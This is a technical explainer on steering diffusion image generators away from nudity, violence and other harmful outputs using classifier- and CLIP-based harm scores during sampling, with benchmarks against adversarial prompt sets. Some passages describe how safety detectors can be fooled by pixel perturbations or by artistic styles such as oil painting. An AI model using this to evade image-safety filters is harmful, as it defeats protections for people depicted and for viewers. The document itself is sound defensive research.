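# Safety guidance during diffusion sampling with classifier and embedding-based harm scores

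## How diffusion models make images and where guidance enters

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes an image by starting with random noise and removing it in many small steps. Stable Diffusion and many other text-to-image systems work this way. Their developers train them on pictures and captions from the web, some of which are sexual, violent or copyrighted. The models can reproduce this material even when a prompt does not openly mention it. Safety guidance is one way to prevent this. At some or all of the steps, a program estimates how harmful the finished image would be, calculates which small change would lower that estimate, and makes the change before the next step. This does not alter the diffusion model's weights.

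Other safeguards act before or after sampling. A prompt filter refuses requests whose wording looks harmful. An output filter checks the finished image and withholds it if it fails. Fine-tuning the model or editing its weights directly is meant to remove a harmful concept from the model. Tan, Cai and Asif (2026), in *Modular Energy Steering for Safe Text-to-Image Generation with Foundation Models*, argue that filters block too many harmless requests and still miss prompts built to evade them, and that weight changes need curated training data and often lower image quality. They propose a guidance method, so they have a stake in the comparison. Guidance also has drawbacks, because it adds computation during sampling and depends on whatever model estimates the harm.

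### Adding noise and taking it away

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the recipe that much later work builds on. They take a clean image x₀ and mix Gaussian noise into it over T steps. Because the noise is Gaussian, there is no need to go through the steps one at a time. A single formula gives the noisy image at any step t:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

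Here ε is random noise with the same dimensions as the image, and ᾱ_t is a number that falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t grows. Ho and colleagues used T = 1000 and a fixed schedule for ᾱ_t. Under that schedule, the clean image has a weight of about 0.28 at t = 500 and the noise has a weight of 0.96. By the last step the image's weight is below 0.01, so x_T is effectively noise.

Training needs only this formula. The program picks an image, a step t and a noise sample ε, uses the formula to mix the image and noise, and gives the network the result x_t together with t. The network predicts the noise, and the training loss is the squared error between its prediction ε_θ(x_t, t) and ε.

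Generation runs in the other direction. The sampler draws pure noise x_T, asks the network for its noise prediction, subtracts a fraction of it, adds back a little fresh noise z, and repeats:

x_(t−1) = (x_t − (1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √α_t + σ_t · z

The α_t are the per-step factors whose running product is ᾱ_t, and σ_t sets how much fresh noise is added. A popular variant called DDIM adds no fresh noise and uses far fewer steps, often 50. With either method, the image forms from coarse to fine, with detail sharpening as the noise is removed, as described in *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025). This gradual process makes steering possible because it provides intermediate states to correct, which a generator that produced its image in one pass would not.

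### The score

The mathematics of guidance uses a quantity called the score. It is the gradient of the log probability density, ∇ log q(x_t), where q(x_t) is the density of noisy images at a given noise level. (Gradients in this section are with respect to x_t.) The score is a vector of the same size as the image, and it gives the direction in which to change the values of the noisy image to make it more probable. It is different from a harm score, which is a single number rating how harmful an image is.

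A network trained to predict noise has already learned the score. To see why, fix one clean image x₀. The noisy versions of it form a Gaussian cloud centred on √ᾱ_t · x₀ with variance 1 − ᾱ_t, and the gradient of the log-density of that cloud is −ε/√(1 − ᾱ_t). It points back along the noise towards the centre. Many clean images could have led to the same x_t, and the true score is the average of this expression over all of them, weighted by how likely each one is. A network that minimises squared error learns exactly such an average. Hence the relation that Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, use:

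∇ log q(x_t) ≈ −ε_θ(x_t, t) / √(1 − ᾱ_t)

To add a term to the score, a sampler can subtract a rescaled copy of that term from the predicted noise and otherwise run unchanged. Newer systems such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use flow matching, a related technique in which the network predicts a velocity instead of noise. Linear formulas convert between the two predictions, so guidance also works with flow matching.

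### Latents and text embeddings

Running a thousand, or even fifty, network passes over every pixel takes a lot of computation. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021), the work behind Stable Diffusion, moved the process into a compressed space. An encoder shrinks the image to a smaller array called a latent, the diffusion model adds and removes noise there, and a decoder turns the finished latent into pixels in a single pass. This complicates safety guidance because a nudity detector takes an image as input, so the latent has to go through the decoder before the detector can rate it, and any gradient has to pass back through the decoder. Below, x_t stands for the noisy latent wherever the model works on latents.

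The prompt enters through a text encoder, which converts it into a list of vectors, the text embedding c. Stable Diffusion v1.4, the model in most of the experiments on safety guidance, takes its encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks that map images and texts into one shared space where matching pairs lie close together. Inside the denoising network, cross-attention layers connect the embedding to the image. Each position in the latent produces a query vector, each vector in c produces a key and a value, and the layer computes

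softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

where Q, K and V collect the queries, keys and values, and d is their dimension. Each position thus receives a weighted mixture of information from the prompt, with the largest weights on the parts that match it best. The noise prediction becomes ε_θ(x_t, c, t), and the score becomes that of q(x_t | c), the distribution of noisy images for this prompt.

The network receives the text embedding c as input at every step, and c can differ between steps. A safeguard can therefore change either the noisy latent or c.

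### The distribution that safe sampling aims at

What should a safe sampler produce? Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give a precise answer. They attach to each image a label o, equal to 1 if the image is safe and 0 if it is not, and aim to sample from

q(x₀ | c, o=1)

This is the distribution of images that the model would make for the prompt, restricted to the safe ones. One could sample from it by brute force, generating images until one passes inspection by a perfect judge. If 19 out of 20 images for a prompt are harmful, this takes 20 attempts on average, and it becomes impractical when safe images are much rarer. Guidance is meant to sample from the same distribution in a single run.

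To do so it needs the score of the safe distribution at every noise level. Bayes' rule gives

q(x_t | c, o=1) = q(x_t | c) · q(o=1 | x_t, c) / q(o=1 | c)

Take logarithms, then gradients. The denominator does not depend on x_t and drops out:

∇ log q(x_t | c, o=1) = ∇ log q(x_t | c) + ∇ log q(o=1 | x_t, c)

The first term is the ordinary prompted score, which the diffusion model already supplies. The second term is the safety guidance, which contains q(o=1 | x_t, c), the probability that the finished image will be safe given the unfinished image x_t and the prompt c.

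If every way of finishing the image is safe, the probability of a safe result is 1 throughout the neighbourhood and its gradient is zero, so an ideal method would leave sampling from harmless prompts unchanged. When the gradient is not zero, it shifts the sample only as far as the probabilities require. Na and colleagues illustrate the target distribution with a two-dimensional example, in which the prompt alone gives points scattered around (1, 0) and safety is highest at (1, 2). The safe distribution is then centred halfway between them, at (1, 1), with half the original variance.

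The probability q(o=1 | x_t, c) is unknown, and training a classifier to estimate it would require images at every noise level, paired with prompts and safety labels.

### Classifier guidance and classifier-free guidance

The same decomposition had served another purpose in 2021. Dhariwal and Nichol wanted images of a chosen class y, such as a breed of dog, and trained a classifier on noisy images to estimate p(y | x_t). At each step they changed the predicted noise to

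ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t) − s · √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ∇ log p(y | x_t)

This is classifier guidance. It follows Bayes' rule when s = 1, and a larger s sharpens the classifier's distribution, as if p(y | x_t) had been raised to the power s.

Safety guidance inherits a problem they found when choosing s. They began with a model trained without class labels on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. At s = 1, the classifier gave the finished images a probability of around 50% of belonging to the intended class, but they did not look like that class to a person. At s = 10, the probability rose to nearly 100% and the images did match, but they were less varied. Recall, the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones, dropped from 0.65 to 0.44. For a model that already took the class as input, s = 1 gave better overall quality than s = 10. The right strength therefore depends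 on the model, and the classifier's probability is a poor guide to it.

*Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022; short version 2021) raised two objections to using a classifier. The classifier must work on noisy images, so an off-the-shelf one generally won't do. Following its gradient also resembles an adversarial attack, which alters an image until a classifier changes its answer while the content stays the same. Dhariwal and Nichol reported that they could raise the guidance scale tenfold without producing such adversarial images. Even so, the concern is more serious for safety than for generating dog breeds, because safety guidance fails if an image satisfies the detector but remains harmful.

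Their alternative trains a single network both with and without the condition, by replacing c with an empty token ∅ in a random share of training examples, typically a tenth. At sampling time the network makes both predictions, and the sampler extrapolates from one to the other:

ε̃ = (1 + w) · ε_θ(x_t, c) − w · ε_θ(x_t, ∅)

The difference between the two predictions takes the place of the classifier gradient. By Bayes' rule, ∇ log p(c | x_t) equals the prompted score minus the unprompted one, so the generative model contains an implicit classifier. With a real network this holds only approximately, because its outputs need not be the gradient of any function. Classifier-free guidance became standard in text-to-image models. Software usually reports the factor 1 + w as the "guidance scale", and Na and colleagues run Stable Diffusion v1.4 at a scale of 7.5. Negative prompting uses the same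 formula but replaces the empty token with a description of unwanted content.

The kind of safety guidance defined above reintroduces a separate classifier and uses it alongside classifier-free guidance. This classifier can be an ordinary detector, not trained on noisy images, because it is applied to the clean-image estimate, which is the model's prediction, at a noisy step, of the finished image.

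That shortcut is inexact. Lai and colleagues show that adding the gradient of a chosen penalty to the score does not, in general, produce samples from the correspondingly reweighted distribution, even with a perfect model and infinitely small steps. The true q(o=1 | x_t, c) is consistent from one noise level to the next because each value is an average over the possible finished images. A substitute penalty almost never has this property. Practical methods therefore aim to sample from q(x₀ | c, o=1) but cannot guarantee it, so they have to be justified by experiments.

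### Measures and prompt sets

Those experiments use a small stock of measures. Two rate safety, and the others rate what the safeguard does to the images.

| Measure | Definition | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Defense success rate | Share of images from harmful prompts that a judge finds safe | Higher |
| Attack success rate | Share of images from harmful prompts that a judge finds unsafe | Lower |
| Prior preservation | Average perceptual similarity between images made with and without the safeguard from the same starting noise | Higher |
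| FID | Distance between generated images and real photographs in the feature space of an image-recognition network | Lower |
| CLIP score | Similarity between an image and its caption, according to CLIP | Higher |

The first two add up to 1 only if the judge and the prompts are the same, and they often differ. Na and colleagues check for nudity with NudeNet, an open-source detector, and call an image safe if it finds none of four kinds of exposed body part. Tan and colleagues also use NudeNet, but they count an image as unsafe only if the detection probability is at least 60%, or 45% for one of their prompt sets. For violence, Na and colleagues ask the language model GPT-4o whether the image might offend, threaten or distress a viewer.

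Other measures are needed because a model that returned a grey square for every request would have a perfect defense success rate. One of them, prior preservation, is 1 minus LPIPS, a distance between two images computed from a neural network's internal features. It needs careful interpretation on harmful prompts, because the image is supposed to change and a value of 1 would mean that the safeguard had done nothing.

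FID and the CLIP score are usually computed using captions from COCO, a collection of photographs of mostly everyday scenes, so they measure how much the safeguard worsens results for harmless requests. Absolute values are hard to compare between studies, so differences within one study are much more informative. For the same unprotected Stable Diffusion v1.4, Na and colleagues report an FID of 23.22 on 3,000 images, while Tan and colleagues report 20.50 on 30,000.

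The harmful prompts come from public sets: I2P, Ring-A-Bell, P4D, MMA-Diffusion, UnlearnDiffAtk and SneakyPrompt. Researchers optimised most of them to elicit harmful images. Tan and colleagues measured attack success rates on unprotected models. On Stable Diffusion v1.4, the rates were 95% for MMA-Diffusion, 93% for P4D, 75% for Ring-A-Bell and 68% for UnlearnDiffAtk. On the newer Stable Diffusion 3, they were lower, between 57% and 70%.

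Some of the prompt sets are small, and sets with the same name can differ. Na and colleagues use 95 nudity prompts and 250 violence prompts from Ring-A-Bell, 200 nudity prompts from SneakyPrompt, and 304 prompts that they selected from I2P for a high probability of inappropriate results. They note that more than one version of Ring-A-Bell is in circulation, and that the official one, which they use, is harder. They say this is why SAFREE, a rival method that filters the text embedding, does worse in their tests than in its own paper.

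## Choosing a score for harmful content

Researchers usually estimate harm with an existing model trained on noise-free images, such as a nudity detector, CLIP, or a language model that accepts images. Negative prompting instead uses the diffusion model's own predictions. The estimate is written either as a safety function g, which is higher for safer images, or as a harm score, −g. The choice of model matters because if the score does not change when some kind of harmful content appears, its gradient cannot steer sampling away from that content.

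### Detector confidence

For nudity, Na and colleagues build the safety function from the output of NudeNet, the same detector that many studies use as a judge:

g(x₀) = −Σ_b conf(b)

The sum runs over the boxes that the detector draws around nudity in the image x₀, and conf(b) is the detector's confidence in box b, between 0 and 1. notAI-tech's *NudeNet* has 18 labels: nine exposed body parts, seven covered ones, and male and female faces. Whoever builds the score has to decide which labels count.

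One sample output on the project's page lists an exposed belly (0.85), a female face (0.80), two exposed female breasts (0.80 and 0.77), exposed armpits (0.70) and exposed genitalia (0.68). If only female breasts, genitals and the anus count, as in Na and colleagues' evaluation, the harm score is 0.80 + 0.77 + 0.68 = 2.25. The score grows with the number of boxes, so two naked people score about twice as high as one. Because it can exceed 1, it is not a probability.

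Sakurai, Yan and Xu (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Safe Text-Guided Image Generation via Intermediate Clean Estimates*, evaluate with a wider rule. They class an image as exposed if any of the nine exposed parts, which include bellies, feet and armpits, reaches 0.50. An image of a person in a bikini can count as exposed under this rule and still have a harm score of zero under the narrower one.

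The detector also has to supply a gradient. The NudeNet Python package returns plain numbers, which are enough for a filter but can't be differentiated for guidance. notAI-tech also offers the models in PyTorch, which can compute gradients. Even then, if the detector finds no box of the right kind, the harm score and its gradient are both zero. That is right for a harmless image, but it also means that guidance does nothing about nudity the detector misses.

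### Similarity to a description

For violence, Na and colleagues use CLIP similarity, the cosine between the CLIP embeddings of an image and a text:

g(x₀) = −cos(x₀, "bleeding, suffering, with a gun, horror")

The four phrases form a single text with one embedding. They come from keywords that had been used to generate unsafe images in the work on DUO, a fine-tuning method. The score depends on an image's overall resemblance to the text, so it can detect a violent scene that no list of objects would capture, but it can also rise for a film poster or a hunting photograph.

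These cosines are hard to interpret in absolute terms because even a good match is far below 1. Tan and colleagues found an average cosine of about 0.31 between images from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and the captions used to generate them. Sakurai and colleagues made the same comparison with a larger CLIP model and got about 0.26. The cosines of a harmful and a harmless image may therefore differ by only a few hundredths, and a threshold chosen for one CLIP model may not suit another.

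To remove an artist's style, Na and colleagues subtract one similarity from another:

g(x₀) = cos(x₀, "art") − cos(x₀, "Van Gogh")

Any painting resembles both texts to some degree, and the subtraction cancels part of this shared resemblance. The value is near zero when the image resembles Van Gogh about as much as it resembles art in general. Raising g moves the image away from the artist's name and towards "art", so it can remain a painting.

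Embedding-based scores were used to filter images before they were used to guide sampling. Stable Diffusion came with a safety checker that flags a finished image if its CLIP embedding is close to that of any of 17 preset concepts, according to *From Seed to Harvest* (2025). *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) puts the number at 20 and gives "nude", "sex" and "porn" as examples. The checker is an output filter, so it doesn't affect how the image forms.

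### Contrasts between groups of phrases

Tan and colleagues compare the image with a group of harmful phrases and a group of benign ones. Their harm score is

ℓ(x) = log[(1/M) Σ_m exp(cos(x, y⁺_m)/κ)] − log[(1/N) Σ_n exp(cos(x, y⁻_n)/κ)]

where the y⁺ are M harmful phrases, the y⁻ are N benign phrases, and κ is a temperature that CLIP learned during training, about 0.01. For nudity, the harmful group consists of 17 words and phrases taken from SAFREE, among them "Nudity", "Pornography" and "Seductive". The benign group consists of the 100 class names of CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small labelled pictures. These include "apple" and "bed", but also "man" and "woman". Without the last two, the mere presence of a person might count as evidence of nudity.

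Each half of the formula is a log-mean-exponential. At such a low temperature, the largest cosine in the group dominates, so one strong match is enough to raise the score, whereas a plain average would dilute that match. The result has the form of log-odds, and p = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)) converts it into a probability of harm.

Tan and colleagues divide by M and N so that the length of a list does not matter. This works if all the phrases in a group match about equally well. If a single phrase dominates each group, which the low temperature makes likely, the division adds a constant, log(N/M), to the log-odds of harm. With 17 harmful phrases (M) and 100 benign ones (N), the constant is 1.77, so an image that matches its best harmful phrase and its best benign phrase equally well has a harm probability of 0.85 instead of 0.5. This bias towards caution may be welcome in a safeguard, but its size changes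 whenever someone lengthens one of the lists.

The wording of the lists needs the same care. For negative prompting, Na and colleagues use a 17-item list that overlaps with this one and contains "Sexual Orientation", which is not a kind of harmful image. A single bad entry can decide the result when the score depends on the best match.

### The hinge score

Sakurai and colleagues use no benign phrases. Their method, T2S2, compares the image with a library of N prohibited concepts e_k and adds up only the amounts by which the similarities exceed a threshold τ:

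h(x) = Σ_k max(0, cos(x, e_k) − τ)

For nudity, the library contains only the word "nudity", and the threshold τ is 0.19. Values between 0.18 and 0.20 worked well in the paper's experiments. Below the threshold, the score and its gradient are both zero, so the method does not alter the image. When the library contains several concepts, only those above the threshold contribute to the gradient.

A small example shows how the two scores differ. Suppose an image has cosines of 0.27, 0.15 and 0.14 with three harmful phrases, and 0.22 and 0.20 with two benign ones. The hinge at τ = 0.19 ignores the two lower harmful values and the benign phrases:

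h = 0.27 − 0.19 = 0.08

For the group contrast, dividing the cosines by κ = 0.01 gives 27, 15 and 14 for the harmful phrases, and 22 and 20 for the benign ones:

harmful half = log[(e²⁷ + e¹⁵ + e¹⁴)/3] ≈ 25.90

benign half = log[(e²² + e²⁰)/2] ≈ 21.43

ℓ ≈ 25.90 − 21.43 ≈ 4.5, so p ≈ 0.99

Both scores classify the image as harmful, and the contrast does so with near certainty, even though the best harmful phrase leads the best benign one by only 0.05.

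If the first benign cosine rises from 0.22 to 0.28, the hinge stays at 0.08, while the contrast falls to about −1.4, a harm probability of 0.20. If all five original cosines instead fall by 0.09, the hinge drops to zero and the contrast stays at 4.5. The hinge therefore depends on the absolute level of similarity, while the contrast depends on the difference between the groups. This makes the contrast more robust to anything that shifts all similarities together, but it can give a low score to a harmful image that contains a very recognisable harmless object.

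The gradients also differ. The hinge only pushes the image away from the harmful phrase whose cosine is 0.27. Lowering the contrast does this and also pulls the image towards the benign phrases, with weights of 0.88 and 0.12 in the original example.

### Yes or no from a vision-language model

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text. Before it produces the first word, it assigns a probability to every word or word fragment it could begin with. Tan and colleagues turn two of these probabilities into a harm score:

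ℓ(x) = log p(Yes | x, q) − log p(No | x, q)

The question q is "Does this image contain revealing nudity or sexual content?", followed by an instruction to answer with one word. The program then follows the gradient back through the whole model to the image. This requires access to the model's weights, and the method uses InternVL2-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters.

On Stable Diffusion v1.4, the vision-language model did better than CLIP on three of four sets of nudity prompts and very slightly worse on the other:

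| Scorer | P4D | Ring-A-Bell | MMA-Diffusion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 74.7% | 95.2% | 67.6% | 4.0 |
| CLIP group contrast | 10.5% | 10.1% | 15.5% | 21.8% | 6.7 |
| Yes/No log-odds | 11.2% | 1.3% | 11.5% | 7.8% | 10.3 |

The percentages are attack success rates, measured with NudeNet. NudeNet was not used in the guidance, so neither scorer had the advantage of being evaluated with its own scores.

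A larger scorer is not reliably better. Tan and colleagues tried four sizes of InternVL2, and the version with 4 billion parameters let through more harmful images than the one with 2 billion on all four prompt sets, for example 20.4% against 4.9% on UnlearnDiffAtk. The smallest version, with 1 billion, was safe but badly damaged images for harmless captions, with an FID of 143 on 1,000 images against about 75 for the others. They suggest that calibration matters more than size, but they did not measure calibration.

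The score depends on how the question is worded. In tests by Qu and colleagues, GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, had an overall F1 score of 0.61 when they asked it only to classify an image as safe or unsafe, and 0.68 and 0.71 when they added definitions. (F1 combines the share of flagged images that are unsafe with the share of unsafe images that are flagged, and 1 is perfect.) One of the templates that Tan and colleagues give for blocking several celebrities asks whether the person is the first celebrity *and* the second, so the correct answer to the literal question is always no.

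### A usable gradient

A filter only needs to classify images correctly, but guidance also depends on the slope of the score, which can be wrong even when the classifier is accurate. *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control* (Sahu, Banerjee and Wu, 2026) proves this by constructing a classifier that adds a ripple of height 1/n and frequency n to the true probability of a class. As n grows, the ripple's height shrinks and the classifier's output approaches the true probability. The ripple's slope does not shrink, because it depends on height times frequency, which stays at 1.

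In a simulation with 50-dimensional inputs, raising n from 10 to 1,000 cut the divergence between predicted and true probabilities from about 0.002 to 0.0000002, but the mean squared error of the gradient stayed at about 0.34. With a taller ripple, of height 1/√n, the predictions still improved while the gradient error rose from about 4 to about 300.

Sahu and colleagues also prove that smoothness limits the error in a classifier's gradients. If the classifier is as smooth as the true probabilities and its divergence from them is ε², the gradient error is at most roughly ε times the number of dimensions. They acknowledge that ordinary deep networks may not meet all the theorem's conditions. The theorem also concerns classifiers trained for each noise level, so it suggests caution with clean-image scorers such as NudeNet or CLIP but does not directly apply to them.

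Some evidence suggests that the warning applies. Qu and colleagues searched for tiny pixel changes that would reverse a classifier's output. Classifiers trained from scratch, such as NudeNet, were the easiest to fool, and vision-language models were harder to fool than conventional classifiers. Guidance follows the slopes of a detector's score, and a detector that such changes can fool has steep slopes unrelated to visible content.

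Gradient-based guidance requires access to the scorer's gradients, however smooth the score is. GPT-4V was the best classifier in the same benchmark, but OpenAI does not expose its gradients, so Qu and colleagues had to leave it out of the gradient-based attacks. It cannot guide a sampler with gradients for the same reason.

### A known range

Any threshold or step size presupposes a scale, and the harm scores above have very different ones:

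| Harm score | Possible values | Gradient is zero when |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of detector confidences | 0 upwards | The detector returns no box that counts |
| Similarity to one text | −1 to 1 | Practically never |
| Difference of two similarities | −2 to 2 | Practically never |
| Group contrast with κ = 0.01 | −200 to 200 | Practically never |
| Yes/No log-odds | Any number | Practically never |
| Hinge over N concepts | 0 to N(1 − τ) | No similarity exceeds τ |

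Scores whose gradient never vanishes need a separate threshold, or they will alter harmless images too.

Some methods also restrict the range. Safe Data Guidance (SDG), the variant that Na and colleagues apply to the noisy image, uses the gradient of log g, so g has to lie between 0 and 1. The artist score can be negative, and they replace it with

g(x₀) = (cos(x₀, "art") + 1) / (cos(x₀, "art") + cos(x₀, artist) + 2)

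With cosines of 0.22 for "art" and 0.28 for the artist, the score is 1.22/2.50 = 0.488. Swapping the two values gives 0.512, so a clear change in style moves the score by about 0.02. The nudity and violence functions, as the authors define them, are not positive either, and the authors give no converted version. One simple conversion would be g = e^(−harm score), whose logarithm is the negative of the harm score.

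### Ranking and proportionality

Suppose one image has a 0.9 probability of being safe and another has a 0.3 probability. A score that gives them 0.45 and 0.15 halves both probabilities. This constant factor disappears from the gradient of the logarithm, so the score gives exactly the right guidance. A score that gives them 0.6 and 0.5 also ranks the images correctly, but it gives the wrong guidance because it shrinks the ratio between them from 3 to 1.2.

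For a filter, ranking is enough, since somebody can always choose a suitable cut-off. For guidance, the shape of the score matters too. Na and colleagues illustrate this in their two-dimensional example with two safety functions of the distance r from the safest point:

g₁ = exp(−r²/2) and g₂ = exp(−r⁴/2)

Both functions fall steadily with distance, so they rank any two points the same way. At distance r, the gradient of log g₁ pulls a point towards safety with strength r, and that of log g₂ with strength 2r³. At a distance of 2, where the prompt's own distribution is centred, the pulls are 2 and 16, so the second is eight times too strong. At a distance of 0.5 they are 0.5 and 0.25, so the second is half as strong as it should be. These errors distort the resulting samples, more so when the gradient acts on the image than on the text embedding.

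None of the scores in this section is proportional to the probability of safety by design. The two log-odds scores come closest, because they at least convert into a probability. If p is the probability of harm, 1 − p is that of safety, and

∇ log(1 − p) = −p · ∇ℓ

Tan and colleagues multiply the gradient of ℓ by p and by a constant of 10. They present this as a way to push harder when harm is more likely, but it is also ten times the correct term from Bayes' rule, provided p is a trustworthy probability. That isn't guaranteed, because CLIP learned its temperature for matching pictures with captions, and a different benign list would change p for the same image.

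A classifier's probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the images it gives an 80% chance of being harmful are in fact harmful. *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation* (2023) argues that for sufficiently smooth classifiers a low calibration error indicates a good gradient, and reports that better-calibrated classifiers produced better images. The evidence for safety scores mostly concerns ranking rather than calibration. For instance, Tan and colleagues show that both of their scorers give clearly higher values to unsafe prompts than to safe ones, averaged over 100 prompts.

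It is also unclear what a safety score should be proportional to. In *UnsafeBench*, three of the paper's authors used written definitions to sort 12,932 images into safe, unsafe and unclassifiable. Their agreement was 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, a level Qu and colleagues call moderate.

### Specialist detectors and general models

Na and colleagues credit part of their success on nudity to NudeNet. A detector, they argue, picks up visual cues that are hard to put into words, and it is especially useful against adversarial prompts, whose text may look like nonsense. *UnsafeBench* seems to point the other way. Qu and colleagues tested eight classifiers on about 10,000 real and AI-generated images in 11 categories of harm. These are some of the F1 scores:

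| Classifier | Sexual, real | Sexual, AI-generated | Violence | Hate | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 | – | – | – |
| Stable Diffusion safety checker | 0.833 | 0.727 | – | – | – |
| Q16 | – | – | 0.648 | 0.533 | 0.483 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 | 0.550 | 0.210 | 0.590 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 | 0.738 | 0.423 | 0.590 |

A dash means the classifier does not cover the category. LLaVA is an open vision-language model. Q16 compares an image's CLIP embedding with learned embeddings for acceptable and unacceptable content.

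NudeNet had the lowest overall F1 for sexual images of the seven classifiers that cover them. Two things make the contradiction less serious. Sexual content is a wider category than exposed body parts, so even a perfect detector of body parts will miss some of it. Qu and colleagues also describe NudeNet as built on Xception, while the current package uses the newer YOLOv8, so their F1 score may not apply to the current version.

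The guidance experiments do not show which scorer is better either. Na and colleagues used NudeNet for nudity and CLIP for violence, never both for the same harm, so their results cannot separate the effect of the scorer from that of the harm. For nudity, they also used NudeNet both to guide sampling and to evaluate the images. To check for bias, they evaluated the images again with an unrelated classifier from Falcons.ai. Individual results shifted, but their method still outperformed the other methods at similar levels of prior preservation.

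A specialist model is therefore the better choice when the harm closely matches its labels, as with exposed body parts. A general model suits harms that take many forms. Na and colleagues needed only a line of text for their violence score. In their tests, DUO, which learns from pairs of safe and unsafe images, was the strongest competing method on nudity but was less competitive on violence, which they attribute to the variety of violent content.

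Several studies combine the two kinds. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) uses Q16 in addition to NudeNet in its evaluation. The combination covers most categories, but Qu and colleagues calculate an overall F1 of only 0.665 for it.

Detectors trained on photographs are less reliable on other styles. In the same benchmark, they often missed nudity and violence in painterly images and in images arranged in a grid. Turning correctly classified photographs into oil paintings confirmed the effect of style, as accuracy generally fell when the style became stronger. Diffusion models can produce such styles on request, so a prompt that asks for an oil painting may also weaken the score.

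### Harms without a detector

There is usually no detector for a particular person, character or artist, but a CLIP score needs only the name. Sakurai and colleagues use the bare name of a cartoon character or painter, which for painters worked better than a fuller phrase about a painting in the artist's style. Tan and colleagues use both a celebrity's name and "A photo of" followed by the name. They chose their celebrities partly because CLIP already recognised them well, so the good results are weak evidence that the method works for less famous people. CLIP has no useful embedding for a private individual's name.

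Longer lists can degrade harmless images and let more prohibited content through. When Sakurai and colleagues added Mickey Mouse and Elsa to a library containing "nudity", the FID for harmless captions hardly changed. Adding Pablo Picasso raised it from 12.8 to 27.2, and the share of P4D images with detectable nudity rose from 24% to 34%. They suspect that the concepts leave too little safe space between them. They also say that CLIP's boundary between prohibited and harmless content is too coarse, so a harmless image can lose a texture or style that it shares with a prohibited one.

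A score can also describe a property that is not harmful in any single image. To reduce gender stereotypes, Na and colleagues penalise the squared difference between an image's similarity to "a photo of male nurse" and its similarity to "a photo of female nurse". Without guidance, all 250 nurses that Stable Diffusion v1.4 generated were female-presenting. With the strongest guidance they tried, 117 were male-presenting. But the penalty is smallest when each image is equally similar to both descriptions, so it does not directly measure whether the set is balanced. Image quality also fell as the guidance became stronger.

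Hateful images are harder to detect. The best F1 in *UnsafeBench* was 0.533, from Q16, which missed 31% of the hateful images. GPT-4V missed 14% but wrongly flagged 43% of the harmless ones. Both missed the same 58 hateful images, including some with swastika tattoos and antisemitic caricatures. A better model or a more specific list might help with these. Neither would help when the harm depends on facts outside the image, such as whether the person shown consented to it or whether somebody is passing it off as news, because a score computed from the image alone is the same in either case.

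## Scoring an image before it is finished

For most of the sampling process, the only image available to score is noisy, and a detector trained on finished images can be useless on it. In *FLOWGUARD*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) decoded the latents of nine image generators at step 20 of 50 and gave the results to the Falcons.ai classifier, which expects ordinary images. The classifier flagged all of them, including the harmless ones. LlavaGuard, a vision-language model built for moderation, missed all the harmful images from two of the generators.

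One remedy is to train a classifier on noisy images, as Dhariwal and Nichol did. Na and colleagues point out that, for safety, the training would have to cover many prompts as well as every noise level. Each new kind of harm would need another round of training. Producing the data alone can take a long time. *InGuard* (2026), a safeguard from Alibaba, includes a detector for intermediate latents. Generating one training example took between 5 and 28 seconds, depending on the generator. At that rate, the largest training set, with 50,000 examples, takes one GPU between 69 and 390 hours to generate.

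The other remedy, which most safety guidance uses, is to score the clean-image estimate with an existing detector.

### The clean-image estimate

The network predicts the noise in x_t, so a program can subtract that noise and rescale what is left:

x̂₀ = (x_t − √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, c, t)) / √ᾱ_t

Take a single value in the latent, with a cumulative signal ᾱ_t of 0.25, x_t = 1.0 and a predicted noise of 0.8. The image has a weight of √0.25 = 0.5 and the noise a weight of √0.75 ≈ 0.866, so

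x̂₀ = (1.0 − 0.866 × 0.8) / 0.5 ≈ 0.61

The sampler has already computed the noise prediction, so the estimate itself is almost free. The costs come from decoding and scoring it.

The same estimate can be written with the score, the gradient of the log-density:

x̂₀ = (x_t + (1 − ᾱ_t) · ∇ log q(x_t | c)) / √ᾱ_t

This is Tweedie's formula, a result from statistics. With the true score, it gives the average of all the clean images that could have led to x_t, weighted by their probability given x_t. Early estimates look blurred because they average over many different images.

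Dividing by √ᾱ_t also magnifies the network's mistakes. If the predicted noise in the example were 0.9 instead of 0.8, the estimate would drop from 0.61 to 0.44, a change 1.7 times as large as the error. At ᾱ_t = 0.01 the factor is about 10, and at ᾱ_t = 0.9 it is a third.

For flow-matching models the formula is simpler. The noisy latent is z_t = (1 − t) · z₀ + t · ε, and the network predicts the velocity v = ε − z₀. Substituting one into the other gives

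ẑ₀ = z_t − t · v

With t = 0.5, z_t = 1.0 and v = 0.8, the estimate is 0.6. Some papers, including *InGuard*, count time from noise to image, which reverses the velocity and changes the formula to z_t + (1 − t) · v. The formula is exact for a single pair of image and noise, but the network learns an average velocity over many such pairs, so the estimate is also an average.

### The average image and the average score

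Guidance needs the average score of the possible finished images. Scoring the clean-image estimate gives something else, the score of their average. Na and colleagues get from one to the other in two approximations:

E[g(x₀)] ≈ g(E[x₀]) ≈ g(x̂₀)

The averages are over the clean images that could have produced x_t for the given prompt. The first approximation replaces the average score with the score of the average image, and the second replaces the true denoiser with a learned network.

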